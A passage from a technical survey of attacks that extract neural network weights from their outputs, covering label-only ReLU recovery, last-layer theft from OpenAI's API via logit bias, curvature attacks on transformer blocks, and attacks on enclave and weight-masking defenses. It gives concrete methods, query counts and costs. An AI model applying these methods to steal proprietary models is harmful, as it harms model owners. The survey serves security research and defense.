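Signature recovery needed three fixes, two of them for problems that Liu and colleagues had encountered when using logits. Some weights were missing because the earlier neuron was off at every intersection point collected for the target neuron. The attack first follows the target neuron's boundary towards a region where the earlier neuron is on. If there is no such region, it uses cross-layer extraction to recover the weight from the next layer. Neurons in deeper layers also produced false signatures. To detect these, the attack predicts where the decision boundary should bend if a signature is real,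 and checks whether it bends there.

The third problem arises only when the network returns just labels. Deep inside a network, random inputs produce few different patterns of active neurons, so several intersection points may lie on the same flat piece of the decision boundary. That piece passes the test for a neuron's boundary, so the attack rejects candidates that match the normals it has measured.

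Signs also become less certain in deeper layers because small errors accumulate. The attack determines the clearest signs first and uses them to decide the others. Finally, it flips any sign if doing so makes the whole layer fit the measured normals better.

| Target | Hidden layers | Intersection points collected | Queries | Same label as the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 98.48% |
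| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 100.00% |
| MNIST | 6 | 400,000 | 106 billion | 99.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 400,000 | 106 billion | 99.74% |

The attack recovered every neuron that was active for more than 1% of random inputs. With each weight vector scaled to length one, the largest error in a hidden neuron's weights was less than 0.00001. The worst copy, of the MNIST network with four hidden layers, had every neuron, so its errors probably come from limited numerical precision.

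Ito and colleagues measured agreement on 100,000 inputs of random noise, not on pictures of digits or clothes. Since they also recovered the weights accurately, the copies probably match the originals on pictures too, but the percentages don't measure that. None of the four networks had a persistent neuron, so the researchers have not yet tested this attack against the obstacle they described in 2025. They also tested only two depths, which is too few to show how the resources needed grow with depth.

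### Queries, precision and rounding

Nearly all the queries went into collecting intersection points. Each point took about 265,000 queries because the attacker has to find 784 entries for each of two normals by repeated search. At 1,800 requests a minute, the limit on Google's image service in 2019, the attack on four hidden layers would take about five and a half years, and the attack on six hidden layers would take more than a century. This limit doesn't apply to an owner who attacks a model on their own hardware, or to anyone who holds a device that runs the model and returns only labels.

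The network with 935,370 parameters would require far more queries. It has 3,072 inputs, and its later layers can require millions of intersection points. If the number of queries per point grows in proportion to the number of inputs, one million points would take about $10^{12}$ queries.

| Attack | Hidden layers | Answers used | Help beyond queries and the architecture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
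| Canales-Martínez and colleagues, 2024 | 8 of 256 neurons | 64-bit logits | Correct signatures | All but ten signs |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | 8 of 8 | 64-bit logits | None | Error below 0.04% on 73% of the input space |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | 3 of 256, 1 of 64 | Labels | Normals, grouping of points, earlier layers | All signatures and signs |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | 4 or 6 of 16 | Labels | None | At least 98.4% of labels agree |

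Rounding the output distorts the slopes that attacks on logits measure, but it doesn't help against an attacker who uses only labels, as long as the service picks the winning class before it rounds. The label-only attack by Ito and colleagues needed about 400,000 queries per parameter for a network with four hidden layers, while the 2020 attack on logits took about 90 per parameter for a network with two hidden layers and 4,020 parameters.

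Limits on the input are a more serious obstacle to the label-only attacks, which assume that the attacker can submit any real numbers and that the network computes with high precision. In ordinary image files, pixel values change in steps of about 0.004, so an attacker restricted to such files could locate the decision boundary along one pixel only to within one step. The attacks calculate the boundary's normal by comparing short distances to the boundary along individual pixels, all within a region where no neuron switches. Errors as large as one step would make the normals too inaccurate to use long before the attacker reached the deeper layers.

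## Recovering parts of transformers, 2024 to 2026

The attacks on ReLU networks work forwards from the input by making tiny changes to it. This doesn't work on commercial language models because their users send text, which the service splits into tokens (words or pieces of words) that can't be changed by tiny amounts. Language models are also much larger than the networks in those attacks. Their usual design, the transformer, uses smooth activation functions instead of ReLU and also contains attention layers, which mix information between tokens.

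In 2024 two groups of researchers started at the output end instead and recovered the last layer, or at least its width, from models OpenAI was selling at the time. By late 2026 others had also recovered inner parts of transformers, but only with a kind of access that ordinary services don't offer.

### Why the last layer is exposed

A language model turns a prompt into a hidden vector $g$ of $h$ numbers, then multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to get one logit for each token in its vocabulary:

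$$z = W g$$

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden size $h$. The LLaMA models, for example, have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and hidden sizes from 4,096 to 8,192. An answer from the smallest model contains 32,000 logits, but only 4,096 of these can vary independently.

Take a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden size of 2:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

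| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Logits (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| A | $(3, 4)$ | $(3, 4, 7, 2, -1)$ |
| B | $(5, 0)$ | $(5, 0, 5, 10, 5)$ |
| C | $(3, -4)$ | $(3, -4, -1, 10, 7)$ |

An attacker who sees only the logits can work out that answer C is 1.2 times answer B minus answer A. Every later answer will also be a combination of A and B, so the hidden size must be 2.

The attacker can also write answers A and B as the columns of a $5 \times 2$ matrix, which equals $WG$, where the columns of $G$ are the secret vectors $(3,4)$ and $(5,0)$. A model with $WG$ in place of $W$ and $G^{-1}g$ in place of each hidden vector $g$ would give exactly the same answers, so the attacker has found $W$ up to an invertible change of basis. In a ReLU network the attacker is unsure only of the order and scale of the neurons. The ambiguity is larger here because no activation function acts on each hidden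 number separately.

### From stacked answers to the matrix

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) turned this into an attack. Its attacker knows none of the model's parameters, whereas earlier work had recovered a private final layer on top of a public encoder.

The attacker sends many random prompts and stacks the answers as the columns of a matrix $Q$. The singular value decomposition factors this matrix as $Q = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions, and the singular values on the diagonal of $\Sigma$ measure how far the answers extend along each. In exact arithmetic, $h$ singular values would be positive and the rest zero. Rounding makes the rest small but nonzero, so the attack estimates $h$ by finding the largest ratio between consecutive singular values. The first $h$ columns of $U\Sigma$ equal $WG$ for some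 unknown matrix $G$.

On models with public weights, the researchers could check the result. They chose the $G$ that fitted best and measured the remaining error in $W$:

| Model | True hidden size | Recovered size | Typical error in a weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00004 |
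| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00005 |

A randomly initialised matrix would have an error of about 0.02, 30 to 700 times as large. The odd result for GPT-2 Small comes from the model itself, whose hidden vectors span only 757 dimensions at its usual precision. In 64-bit arithmetic they span all 768, but have very small components in about a dozen of them.

### Getting logits out of a real service

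No service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, and it also let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, for instance to make the model avoid a word. The attack combines the two features. It adds a large bias $B$ to four tokens, which pushes them into the top five beside the model's own favourite, $R$. If $y$ stands for the log-probabilities returned, then for each of the four tokens

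$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

because the constant that softmax subtracts from every log-probability cancels. Four logits per query means about 25,000 queries for one full answer from a model with 100,000 tokens. Finding only the hidden size is cheaper, since slightly more than $h$ logits from each answer are enough.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers attacked five models that were on sale on 1 January 2024:

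| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | \$1 | \$4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | \$2 | \$12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | \$2 | \$12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | \$200 | \$2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | \$800 | \$8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five sizes. Carlini and colleagues recovered the full matrix only for ada and babbage, with typical errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007, and later deleted the data. Their attack was the first to extract precise parameters from a transformer in commercial use, although they saw no immediate practical use for the layer.

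Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently. OpenAI had asked Carlini's team not to publish the sizes of its gpt-3.5-turbo models. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo had a hidden size of about 4,096, for less than \$1,000. The service returned several slightly different results for the same query, probably because copies of the model ran on different hardware. To identify which copy had produced a result, they left two tokens without a bias in each query and used the gap between these tokens' log-probabilities.

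Once an attacker has $h$ full answers, each new one takes far fewer queries. In the five-token example, an attacker who knows answers A and B and sees that a new answer begins with 4 and 3 can calculate that it continues with 7, 5 and 1. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, this reduces the number of queries needed for a full answer from at least 20,000 to about 800.

Finlayson and colleagues saw benefits for customers too. The space that a model's outputs fill differs for every model and shifts when the provider changes the weights, so customers could use it to check which model they are paying for and whether it has changed without notice.

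### What the providers changed

OpenAI and Google both altered their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them, which stopped the attack or made it more expensive. The paper notes that removing the logit bias would prevent the attack, but customers use that feature to control the form of the output. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of that control. Refusing queries that combine a logit bias with log-probabilities makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't stop it, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, then calculate its logit from the bias needed. The best version of this search took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the main attack.

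A provider could also disguise the hidden size by adding extra columns to $W$ and feeding them random noise. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden size of 1,024.

### From any change of basis to a rotation

Most transformers normalise the hidden vector just before the last layer, which gives it a fixed length. (Any learned scaling after that step can count as part of $W$.) The possible hidden vectors then lie on a sphere, and multiplying by $W$ turns the sphere into an ellipsoid. Carlini's team noted that this ellipsoid reveals more about $W$. Khilar (2026) explains why geometrically in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*.

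The three hidden vectors in the example all have length 5, so they show how it works. Write each answer as $s$ times answer A plus $t$ times answer B. The attacker knows these coordinates: $(1,0)$ for A, $(0,1)$ for B and $(-1, 1.2)$ for C. Since all the answers lie on an ellipse centred at zero, their coordinates satisfy

$$a s^2 + b s t + c t^2 = 1$$

A gives $a = 1$, B gives $c = 1$, and C then gives $b = 1.2$. The attacker now knows that the secret vectors behind A and B have equal lengths and that the cosine of the angle between them is $b/2 = 0.6$. The true vectors, $(3,4)$ and $(5,0)$, fit this description, but so does any rotation or reflection of the pair.

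The remaining unknown is therefore an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation, possibly with a reflection. More queries cannot determine it, because rotating the hidden vectors and applying the opposite rotation to $W$ would leave every answer unchanged. For a hidden size of 4,096, the ellipsoid reduces the number of undetermined values from 16.8 million to 8.4 million.

Khilar tested the method on a toy model with a hidden size of 64 and recovered $W$ up to a rotation, with an error of about $6 \times 10^{-16}$. When he added noise to the logits, the error in $W$ grew in proportion to the noise, but the attack still found the right hidden size even when the noise was as large as the logits. Adding noise may therefore protect the weights but not the hidden size.

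Fitting the ellipsoid is much harder for large models. According to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), the number of queries grows slightly faster than the cube of the hidden size, and the computation grows as its sixth power. Going from a hidden size of 64 to 4,096 would multiply the computation by about 70 billion. In the paper, this difficulty allows answers that lie on a model's ellipsoid to serve as a signature, because nobody knows a practical way to produce new ones without the weights.

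### One layer deeper

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to the second-to-last layer. Khilar examined the problem in a second toy model, which has a small nonlinear layer below the normalisation. The hidden vectors have 64 entries, but the inputs to the nonlinear layer vary in only 8 dimensions.

The singular value decomposition gave a hidden size of 40 because the layer bends the 8-dimensional set of inputs into a surface that curves through more dimensions, just as a circle is a one-dimensional curve but needs a plane to contain it. Measuring the surface in small neighbourhoods gave a dimension of 7 to 8, so an attacker can detect the nonlinear layer from the difference between the two results.

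The layer's weights, however, cannot be fully recovered. Its first matrix has 32 rows of 64 weights, but the inputs stay within 8 dimensions, so how the matrix acts on the other 56 never affects an answer. This makes 1,792 of its 2,048 degrees of freedom, or 87.5%, impossible to determine. Khilar attributes this to missing information rather than the lack of a technique.

That conclusion is too strong for attackers who only want a working copy. The 87.5% figure comes from the choice of 8 dimensions out of 64, and the inputs to a real layer may fill many more. A functionally equivalent copy also doesn't need the weights that never affect an answer. The toy model shows why nobody could recover that layer's exact weights from its answers, but an attacker might still be able to build an equivalent layer.

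### Curvature in feed-forward blocks

Two attacks from August 2026 target the feed-forward blocks of a transformer, which alternate with attention layers and hold a large share of its parameters. Both require that the attacker can send any vector directly into one block, rather than only the inputs that prompts produce, and read the block's raw output. Ordinary services allow neither. Their users supply tokens, which earlier layers transform before they reach the block, and later layers transform the block's output before users see it.

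Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, studied blocks of the form $W_2\,\phi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$, where $\phi$ is GELU or SiLU. These functions resemble ReLU with its corner rounded off, so there are no critical points to search for. The rounding does give the output some curvature, however. The Hessian (second-derivative matrix) of output number $r$ is

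$$\nabla^2 f_r(x) = \sum_j v_{rj}\,\phi''(w_j\cdot x + b_j)\; w_j w_j^\top$$

Here $w_j$ holds the weights into neuron $j$, and $v_{rj}$ is the weight from that neuron to the output. Each $w_j w_j^\top$ is a rank-one matrix, so all its rows are multiples of the same vector, $w_j$. Each output's Hessian is a sum of the same rank-one matrices, with different coefficients.

Suppose a block has two neurons, with weights $(1,2)$ and $(3,-1)$, and the attacker measures these Hessians for two outputs:

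$$H_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 11 & 1 \\ 1 & 9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -8 & 5 \\ 5 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The attacker looks for linear combinations of the two matrices that have rank one. Adding the matrices gives rows $(3,6)$ and $(6,12)$, both multiples of $(1,2)$. Subtracting twice the second from the first gives rows $(27,-9)$ and $(-9,3)$, both multiples of $(3,-1)$. The two weight vectors are therefore $(1,2)$ and $(3,-1)$, up to length and sign.

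To measure a Hessian, the attacker uses second differences such as

$$\frac{f(x + \delta e_i) - 2f(x) + f(x - \delta e_i)}{\delta^2}$$

for the diagonal entries and four queries for each pair of different inputs. With $d$ inputs this takes $2d^2 + 1$ queries, or 8,193 for $d = 64$. Each query returns all the outputs, so the same 8,193 queries provide a Hessian for every output. The attacker can then mix them in as many ways as needed without further queries.

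The targets were blocks with 64 inputs and 128 hidden neurons in small image transformers trained on CIFAR-10. A search looked for a single set of 128 directions that could explain all 16 mixed Hessians. With only four Hessians, there are fewer equations than unknowns, and the search found none of the directions accurately.

| | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| Mean alignment (absolute cosine) with the true directions | 0.919 | 0.940 |
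| Directions with an alignment of at least 0.90 | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| Substitute's agreement with the original classifier | 92.8% | 95.0% |
| Accuracy lost by the substitute (percentage points) | 1.24 | 0.57 |

This is much less precise than the recovery of ReLU networks. An alignment of 0.92 corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees, whereas the critical-point attack found weights to many decimal places.

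For the last two rows of the table, Hasan and Vassilev kept the recovered directions fixed and fitted everything else in the block to 12,000 further queries. They then put this substitute block into the original classifier and left the other layers unchanged, so the agreement measures how well they replaced one of the four blocks. They didn't compare the substitute with a block trained from scratch on the same number of queries, so it's unclear how much the recovered directions helped.

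### Rounding, noise and the step size

Small steps magnify errors in the answers, as they do with gradient estimates, but the effect is larger here because the attacker divides by the square of the step. Rounding the block's outputs to four decimals can shift a diagonal entry of the Hessian by up to 2 with a step of 0.01, but only by about 0.002 with a step of 0.3.

Hasan and Vassilev tried both steps on one GELU block:

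| Change to the answers | Alignment, step 0.01 | Alignment, step 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to four decimals | 0.33 | 0.919 |
| Gaussian noise of 0.0001 | 0.33 | 0.908 |

Rounding and added noise each seemed to stop the attack until the attacker took larger steps. The attacker can choose a step size without knowing the true weights, by checking which one lets the recovered directions reproduce the measured Hessians most closely. Each step size tried takes another 8,193 queries. The rounding and noise were both mild, and stronger versions might still stop the attack, though they would make the model somewhat less useful to legitimate users.

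### Gated blocks and opposite inputs

Many current language models use gated feed-forward blocks, in which each hidden unit multiplies two learned sums:

$$f(x) = W_o\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_g x) \odot W_u x\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, recover GLU blocks that have no biases. Second differences again provide candidate directions, here for the rows of the gate matrix $W_g$. The attacker queries opposite inputs, $x$ and $-x$, to find the lengths and signs of these rows.

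A block with one input and one hidden unit shows what this achieves. Let the weight in $W_u$ be 3, and let the gate weight be either 2 or $-2$:

| Gate weight | $f(1)$ | $f(-1)$ | Half the difference | Half the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.28 | 0.72 | 2.28 | 3 |
| $-2$ | $-0.72$ | $-5.28$ | 2.28 | $-3$ |

Half the difference, $(f(1) - f(-1))/2$, is the same for both gates, so the attacker can use differences to fit the length of each gate and the other weights without knowing any signs. The difference depends on the square of the gate's length for small inputs and on the length itself for large ones, so comparing small and large inputs separates the gate from the weights it multiplies. The sums of the same pairs of outputs then give linear equations for the signs, which avoids the search over sign combinations that had slowed the first attacks on ReLU networks.

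Shi and Fu tested blocks from language models with public weights, running them on their own computers. With 64-bit arithmetic the method worked well:

- In six layers of Qwen3-0.6B, they recovered all 3,072 hidden units for all 1,024 inputs and 128 of the 1,024 outputs. The median error in the output was less than 0.001%.
- In a block of Llama-3.2-1B, they found all 8,192 gate directions, but only for 256 of the 2,048 inputs. The median error was 0.2%.
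- In a block of Gemma-3-1B, they covered every input and output, with a median error of 0.49%.

These attacks used between 9.9 and 28.5 million queries to the block. At 10 to 100 milliseconds per query, they would take between 27 hours and 33 days.

Lower precision caused larger errors. When Shi and Fu rounded only the returned numbers, they increased the step from 0.003 to 0.3 for 32-bit numbers and to 5 or more for 16-bit ones. The median error was 0.8% with 32-bit numbers, 1.9% with the 16-bit format FP16, and 8% with BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. When they ran an entire Qwen block in BF16, as services often do, the median error was 4.6%. Most gate directions were accurate, but the worst was nearly perpendicular to the true one, and only about 2% of the recovered weights matched the stored values exactly.

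### Attention and a whole block

An attention head compares the last token with every token in the sequence, turns the resulting scores into weights with softmax, and outputs a weighted average of the tokens multiplied by a matrix. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) also studied how to recover a head's parameters from its answers alone, in a simplified setting that they said had no immediate implications. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) deals with layers with several heads.

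Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, put the pieces together in December. Their target is a complete block, with attention, a feed-forward part and normalisation before each. The attacker sees only what the block outputs for the last token, so neither part is visible by itself. The attack separates them in four stages:

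1. Send sequences for which the attention weights are known in advance. A single token, for example, always gets a weight of 1. Attention then reduces to multiplication by one matrix, the sum of the matrices of all the heads, which the attacker can measure.
2. Use this matrix to calculate what enters the feed-forward part in one-token queries, and recover that part from its inputs and outputs.
3. Send longer sequences, work backwards through the recovered feed-forward part to find what attention produced, and separate the heads.
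4. Adjust all the recovered parameters together until the copy's outputs match the block's.

Zheng and colleagues cope with rounding in the gated case by first training a wider network on ordinary, well-spaced queries. They calculate the curvature from that network's known weights instead of from second differences of the target.

The largest block attacked had 1.05 million parameters and eight attention heads. The attack took fewer than half as many queries as the block had parameters, which is possible because each query returns 256 numbers. The copy's outputs were within 0.11% of the target's in FP16 and 0.82% in BF16, so low precision alone is weak protection for such a block.

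However, all the blocks were synthetic and had no positional encoding, the information about word order that language models normally add. The attacker again chose arbitrary vectors as inputs. Zheng and colleagues describe a parallel attack by Lin and colleagues that handles several layers with positional encoding. That attack was tested on small synthetic models in 128-bit arithmetic, and it needs the final internal vector for every token. A text service accepts only tokens from a fixed list and returns at most scores computed after the last layer.

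## Recovering the private part of a model whose other parameters are known, 2020 to 2026

Many companies download a public model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data, often after replacing its last layer. An attacker who recognises the public model then knows some of the private parameters exactly, or knows close approximations to nearly all of them. This makes recovery far less work than for the networks in the previous sections, and it undermines several schemes for hiding weights on customers' devices.

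### Sign faults in a secret last layer

In the simplest case, the owner freezes every layer of the public network and trains only a new last layer. The frozen part, known as a feature extractor or encoder, turns each input into a list of numbers called features. An attacker can run the same public network to compute exactly what enters the secret last layer.

*SNIFF* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2020) combines knowledge of the model's other parameters with hardware faults. The attacker owns a device that runs the model and returns softmax scores. A fault flips the sign of one stored or computed number in the last layer, and the attacker compares the scores with and without the fault.

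Let $b$ be the bias of one class, $A$ the rest of that class's logit, and $B$ the sum of $e^{f_k}$ over all the other classes. The score $z$ of the class satisfies

$$\frac{1}{z} - 1 = \frac{B}{e^{A + b}}$$

Flipping the sign of the bias changes $b$ to $-b$ and leaves $A$ and $B$ alone. If the faulty score is $\tilde z$, dividing one equation by the other removes both unknowns:

$$\frac{1/\tilde z - 1}{1/z - 1} = e^{2b}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = \frac12 \ln\frac{1/\tilde z - 1}{1/z - 1}$$

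For example, if a class has a score of 0.528 normally and 0.292 after the flip, the ratio is about 2.71 and the bias is 0.5.

A weight works the same way. It contributes $I w$ to the logit, where $I$ is the feature it multiplies, so flipping its sign gives

$$w = \frac{1}{2I} \ln\frac{1/\tilde z - 1}{1/z - 1}$$

The feature must not be zero. The attacker can find a suitable input by running the public network offline.

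Recovering $m$ biases takes $m$ faults and $2m$ runs, one normal and one faulty for each bias. An attacker who kept the same input could reuse one normal run, for a total of $m + 1$ runs. With $n$ features, recovering the weights takes $mn$ faults and $2mn$ runs. For a ten-class model on top of ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, the weights take 20,480 faults and 40,960 runs.

Breier and colleagues tested the formulas on 11 public image networks with a new last layer for CIFAR-10. In 64-bit arithmetic, the errors were at most $10^{-13}$. They made the sign flips in software, so the experiment confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that anyone can produce thousands of precise faults in a real chip. Running the computation twice and comparing the results would detect many such faults, but would double the amount of computation.

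### Solving for the last layer without faults

An attacker who knows the features can often do without the faults. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, studied text classifiers made from a public encoder, such as BERT, and one private linear layer. The encoder turns a text into a vector $y$ of $n$ features. The private layer computes one logit $a_i \cdot y + b_i$ for each class $i$, and the service returns the logarithms of the scores. Subtracting the value for class 1 removes the constant that softmax introduces:

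$$\log p_i - \log p_1 = (a_i - a_1)\cdot y + (b_i - b_1)$$

The attacker can see everything on the left and knows $y$, so each query gives a linear equation for every class but the first. In principle, $n + 1$ different texts are enough. This is the 2016 equation-solving attack on logistic regression, with features in place of raw inputs. The attacker has to know the features but doesn't have to choose them, so ordinary sentences will do, and a service that checks for strange or nearly identical queries would find little to flag.

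This recovers only the differences between the classes' weights, not the stored weights, because adding the same vector to every $a_i$ changes no score. Since the features are known, the ambiguity is much smaller than in the attack on language models' last layers, which found the matrix only up to a change of basis. About 2,049 ordinary queries would give a working copy of the ResNet-50 layer. SNIFF's 20,480 faults also reveal the stored weights themselves, which matter mainly to someone who wants to corrupt them.

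Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tried the attack on SST-2, where the model labels a sentence as positive or negative, and MNLI, where it labels which of three relations holds between two sentences. Agreement is the share of test inputs on which the copy and the target give the same label.

| Task and encoder | Frozen encoder: target's accuracy | Agreement | Fine-tuned encoder: target's accuracy | Agreement |
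|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT-base | 75% | 100% | 91% | 83% |
| SST-2, BERT-small | 70% | 100% | 87% | 79% |
| MNLI, BERT-base | 43% | 100% | 83% | 44% |
| MNLI, BERT-small | 45% | 100% | 77% | 44% |

With a frozen encoder, 513 to 1,536 queries gave a perfect copy of the model. But models with frozen encoders performed poorly, with 43 to 45% accuracy on MNLI, where guessing gives 33%. An owner who wants a good classifier for such a task has to fine-tune the encoder too, and the public encoder then gives only approximate features. With fine-tuning, agreement between the copy and the original fell to 44% on MNLI, even with about 3,500 queries.

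The paper proposed a hybrid attack for targets whose encoder has changed from the public version. The attacker first trains a copy of the whole model, starting from the public encoder and using the target's scores, and then solves for the last layer again using the same scores and features from the trained copy. With 39,270 queries on MNLI, the second step raised agreement with the target from 65.4% to 69.4% for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, but lowered it slightly for BERT-base. The hybrid agreed with the target more often than plain training did in 15 of 18 combinations of model and task, usually by a point or two, so most of the copying comes from training. With only 1,024 or 1,536 queries, plain training was usually better.

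Designers still build systems around a fixed public encoder because it saves computation. *Gecko* (2026) describes one for private inference, with a private head of one layer. In a test on Caltech101, a collection of photographs, the target was 95.5% accurate. Attackers trained copies on the scores from 6,400 queries:

- A copy in which every layer could change reached 85.7%.
- A copy that kept the public backbone fixed reached 83.4%.
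- A copy that kept the exact public encoder fixed reached only 55.8%.

The third attacker had the most accurate knowledge but did worst, which suggests that the poor result came from the training rather than a lack of information. If the private head is linear and the service returns precise scores, solving equations for the head's parameters would be a much harder test of the design than training.

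### Models split between an enclave and a graphics processor

A company that puts its model on customers' phones or machines can't rely on withholding the parameters, because the owner of a device can read its memory. One remedy is a trusted execution environment, or enclave, such as Intel SGX or Arm TrustZone. This is a protected area of a processor that even the operating system can't read. But running a whole network inside an enclave can take up to 50 times as long, according to *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023). Designers therefore put a small part of the model in the enclave and leave the heavy computation to the graphics processor (GPU), whose memory the attacker can read. They hope the visible part is no more useful to the attacker than the model's answers alone.

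Zhang and colleagues tested five such designs against an attacker who also has the public model. The attack is simple:

1. Download the public model from which the owner started.
2. Replace its weights with the private ones wherever these are visible, and keep the public weights where the enclave hides them.
3. Query the device for labels, using less than 1% as many inputs as the original training set contained, and fine-tune the copy on them.

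The table gives the accuracy of the copies for ResNet18, an image network. The last column gives an average over 12 combinations of network and data set, relative to an attacker who sees no private weights but has the same public model and queries.

| What the enclave holds | Copy's accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Copy's accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Average relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.9% | 81.6% | 4.28 |
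| The last layer (DarkneTZ) | 87.6% | 70.1% | 3.92 |
| The first four layers (Serdab) | 93.9% | 78.0% | 4.03 |
| The largest 1% of weights (Magnitude) | 89.9% | 74.8% | 3.91 |
| A random 20% of layers, with the rest rescaled (SOTER) | 92.6% | 79.3% | 3.76 |
| The non-linear layers, with the rest masked (ShadowNet) | 91.6% | 78.5% | 4.28 |
| Everything | 19.9% | 15.4% | 1.00 |

None of the five designs protected the model nearly as well as hiding all of it would. ShadowNet exposes its convolution layers only in masked form, but the attacker could use the public model to recover 95% of the masked weights. As a result, it did no better on average than no protection. The attacker's copies of the models also helped the attacker find out which images had been in the training data.

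Putting more of the model in the enclave helps, but Zhang and colleagues found no rule for how much is enough. When the enclave held the deepest layers of AlexNet, an older image network, it had to do all of the computation on CIFAR-10 to reduce the attack to the black-box level, but only 39% on STL10, another image dataset. An owner would have to attack their own model to find the right share.

They traced the problem to owners fine-tuning the whole network before choosing what to hide, by which time private data had influenced every weight. Their own design, TEESlice, reverses this order by leaving the public network unchanged on the GPU and training small additional pieces, which stay in the enclave. The visible weights are ones the attacker could have downloaded anyway. Copies of models protected this way had a relative accuracy of 1.23, and the enclave did about a tenth of the computation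 that the earlier designs would need for similar protection.

Language models allow a similar split, because owners often fine-tune them by training small added matrices called adapters. In *AegisGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that keeping every adapter in the enclave causes too much delay, since data must constantly pass in and out. They hide only the adapters that would help a thief most, which saves time but again exposes some privately trained weights.

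### Four ways to mask a weight matrix

Masking is an attempt to use the GPU even for private weights. Most of the computation in a layer goes into the product $XW$ of its inputs and its weight matrix. The enclave gives the GPU a disguised matrix $\tilde W$, receives $X\tilde W$, and corrects the result. Adding a completely random matrix $R$ would hide $W$ well, but the enclave would then have to subtract $XR$, which takes as much work as computing $XW$. Practical masks therefore need some structure that lets the enclave undo them with less computation.

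Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, reduced the published schemes they examined to four basic masks:

| Mask | What the GPU sees | How the enclave corrects the result |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | $W\Pi$, the columns in a secret order | Puts the columns of the result back in order |
| Scaling | $WD$, each column multiplied by a secret number | Divides each column of the result by its number |
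| Sparse noise | $W + S$, with a few entries changed | Subtracts $XS$, which is cheap because $S$ is mostly zeros |
| Low-rank noise | $W + PQ^\top$, where $P$ and $Q$ have only a few columns | Subtracts $(XP)Q^\top$, two thin products |

Low-rank noise disguises the matrix less thoroughly than it seems to. It changes every entry, but the change to each column is a linear combination of the few columns of $P$.

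### Matching directions with the public model

Permutation and scaling share the weakness that they change the order and lengths of columns but not their directions. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, found that fine-tuning hardly changes the directions either. In the three transformers they measured, the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between a private column and the public column it came from was 0.0006, an angle of about two degrees. The next closest public column was 0.80 away, or about 78 degrees.

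Suppose the public matrix has the columns $(1, 2)$ and $(3, -1)$, and fine-tuning changes them to $(1.1, 2)$ and $(3, -0.9)$. The enclave swaps them and multiplies them by 2 and 0.5. The attacker sees the columns in the first row and compares each with the public ones:

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | $(1.5, -0.45)$ | $(2.2, 4)$ |
| Cosine with public $(1, 2)$ | 0.17 | 1.00 |
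| Cosine with public $(3, -1)$ | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Rescaled to the length of its match | $(3.03, -0.91)$ | $(1.08, 1.96)$ |
| True private column | $(3, -0.9)$ | $(1.1, 2)$ |

ArrowMatch, the attack by Wang and colleagues, uses the cosines to recover the columns' order and the public lengths to get a good estimate of the scaling. A little fine-tuning on the target's answers then corrects the remaining errors. Wang and colleagues used the attack against five masking schemes on four transformers, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and it matched more than 98% of the columns correctly. The copies were on average 1.67 times as accurate as those of a black-box attacker, compared with 1.70 times for an attacker who saw every weight unmasked. These ratios are lower than those of Zhang and colleagues mainly because the black-box attacker did much better on these tasks, so the two sets can't be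 compared directly.

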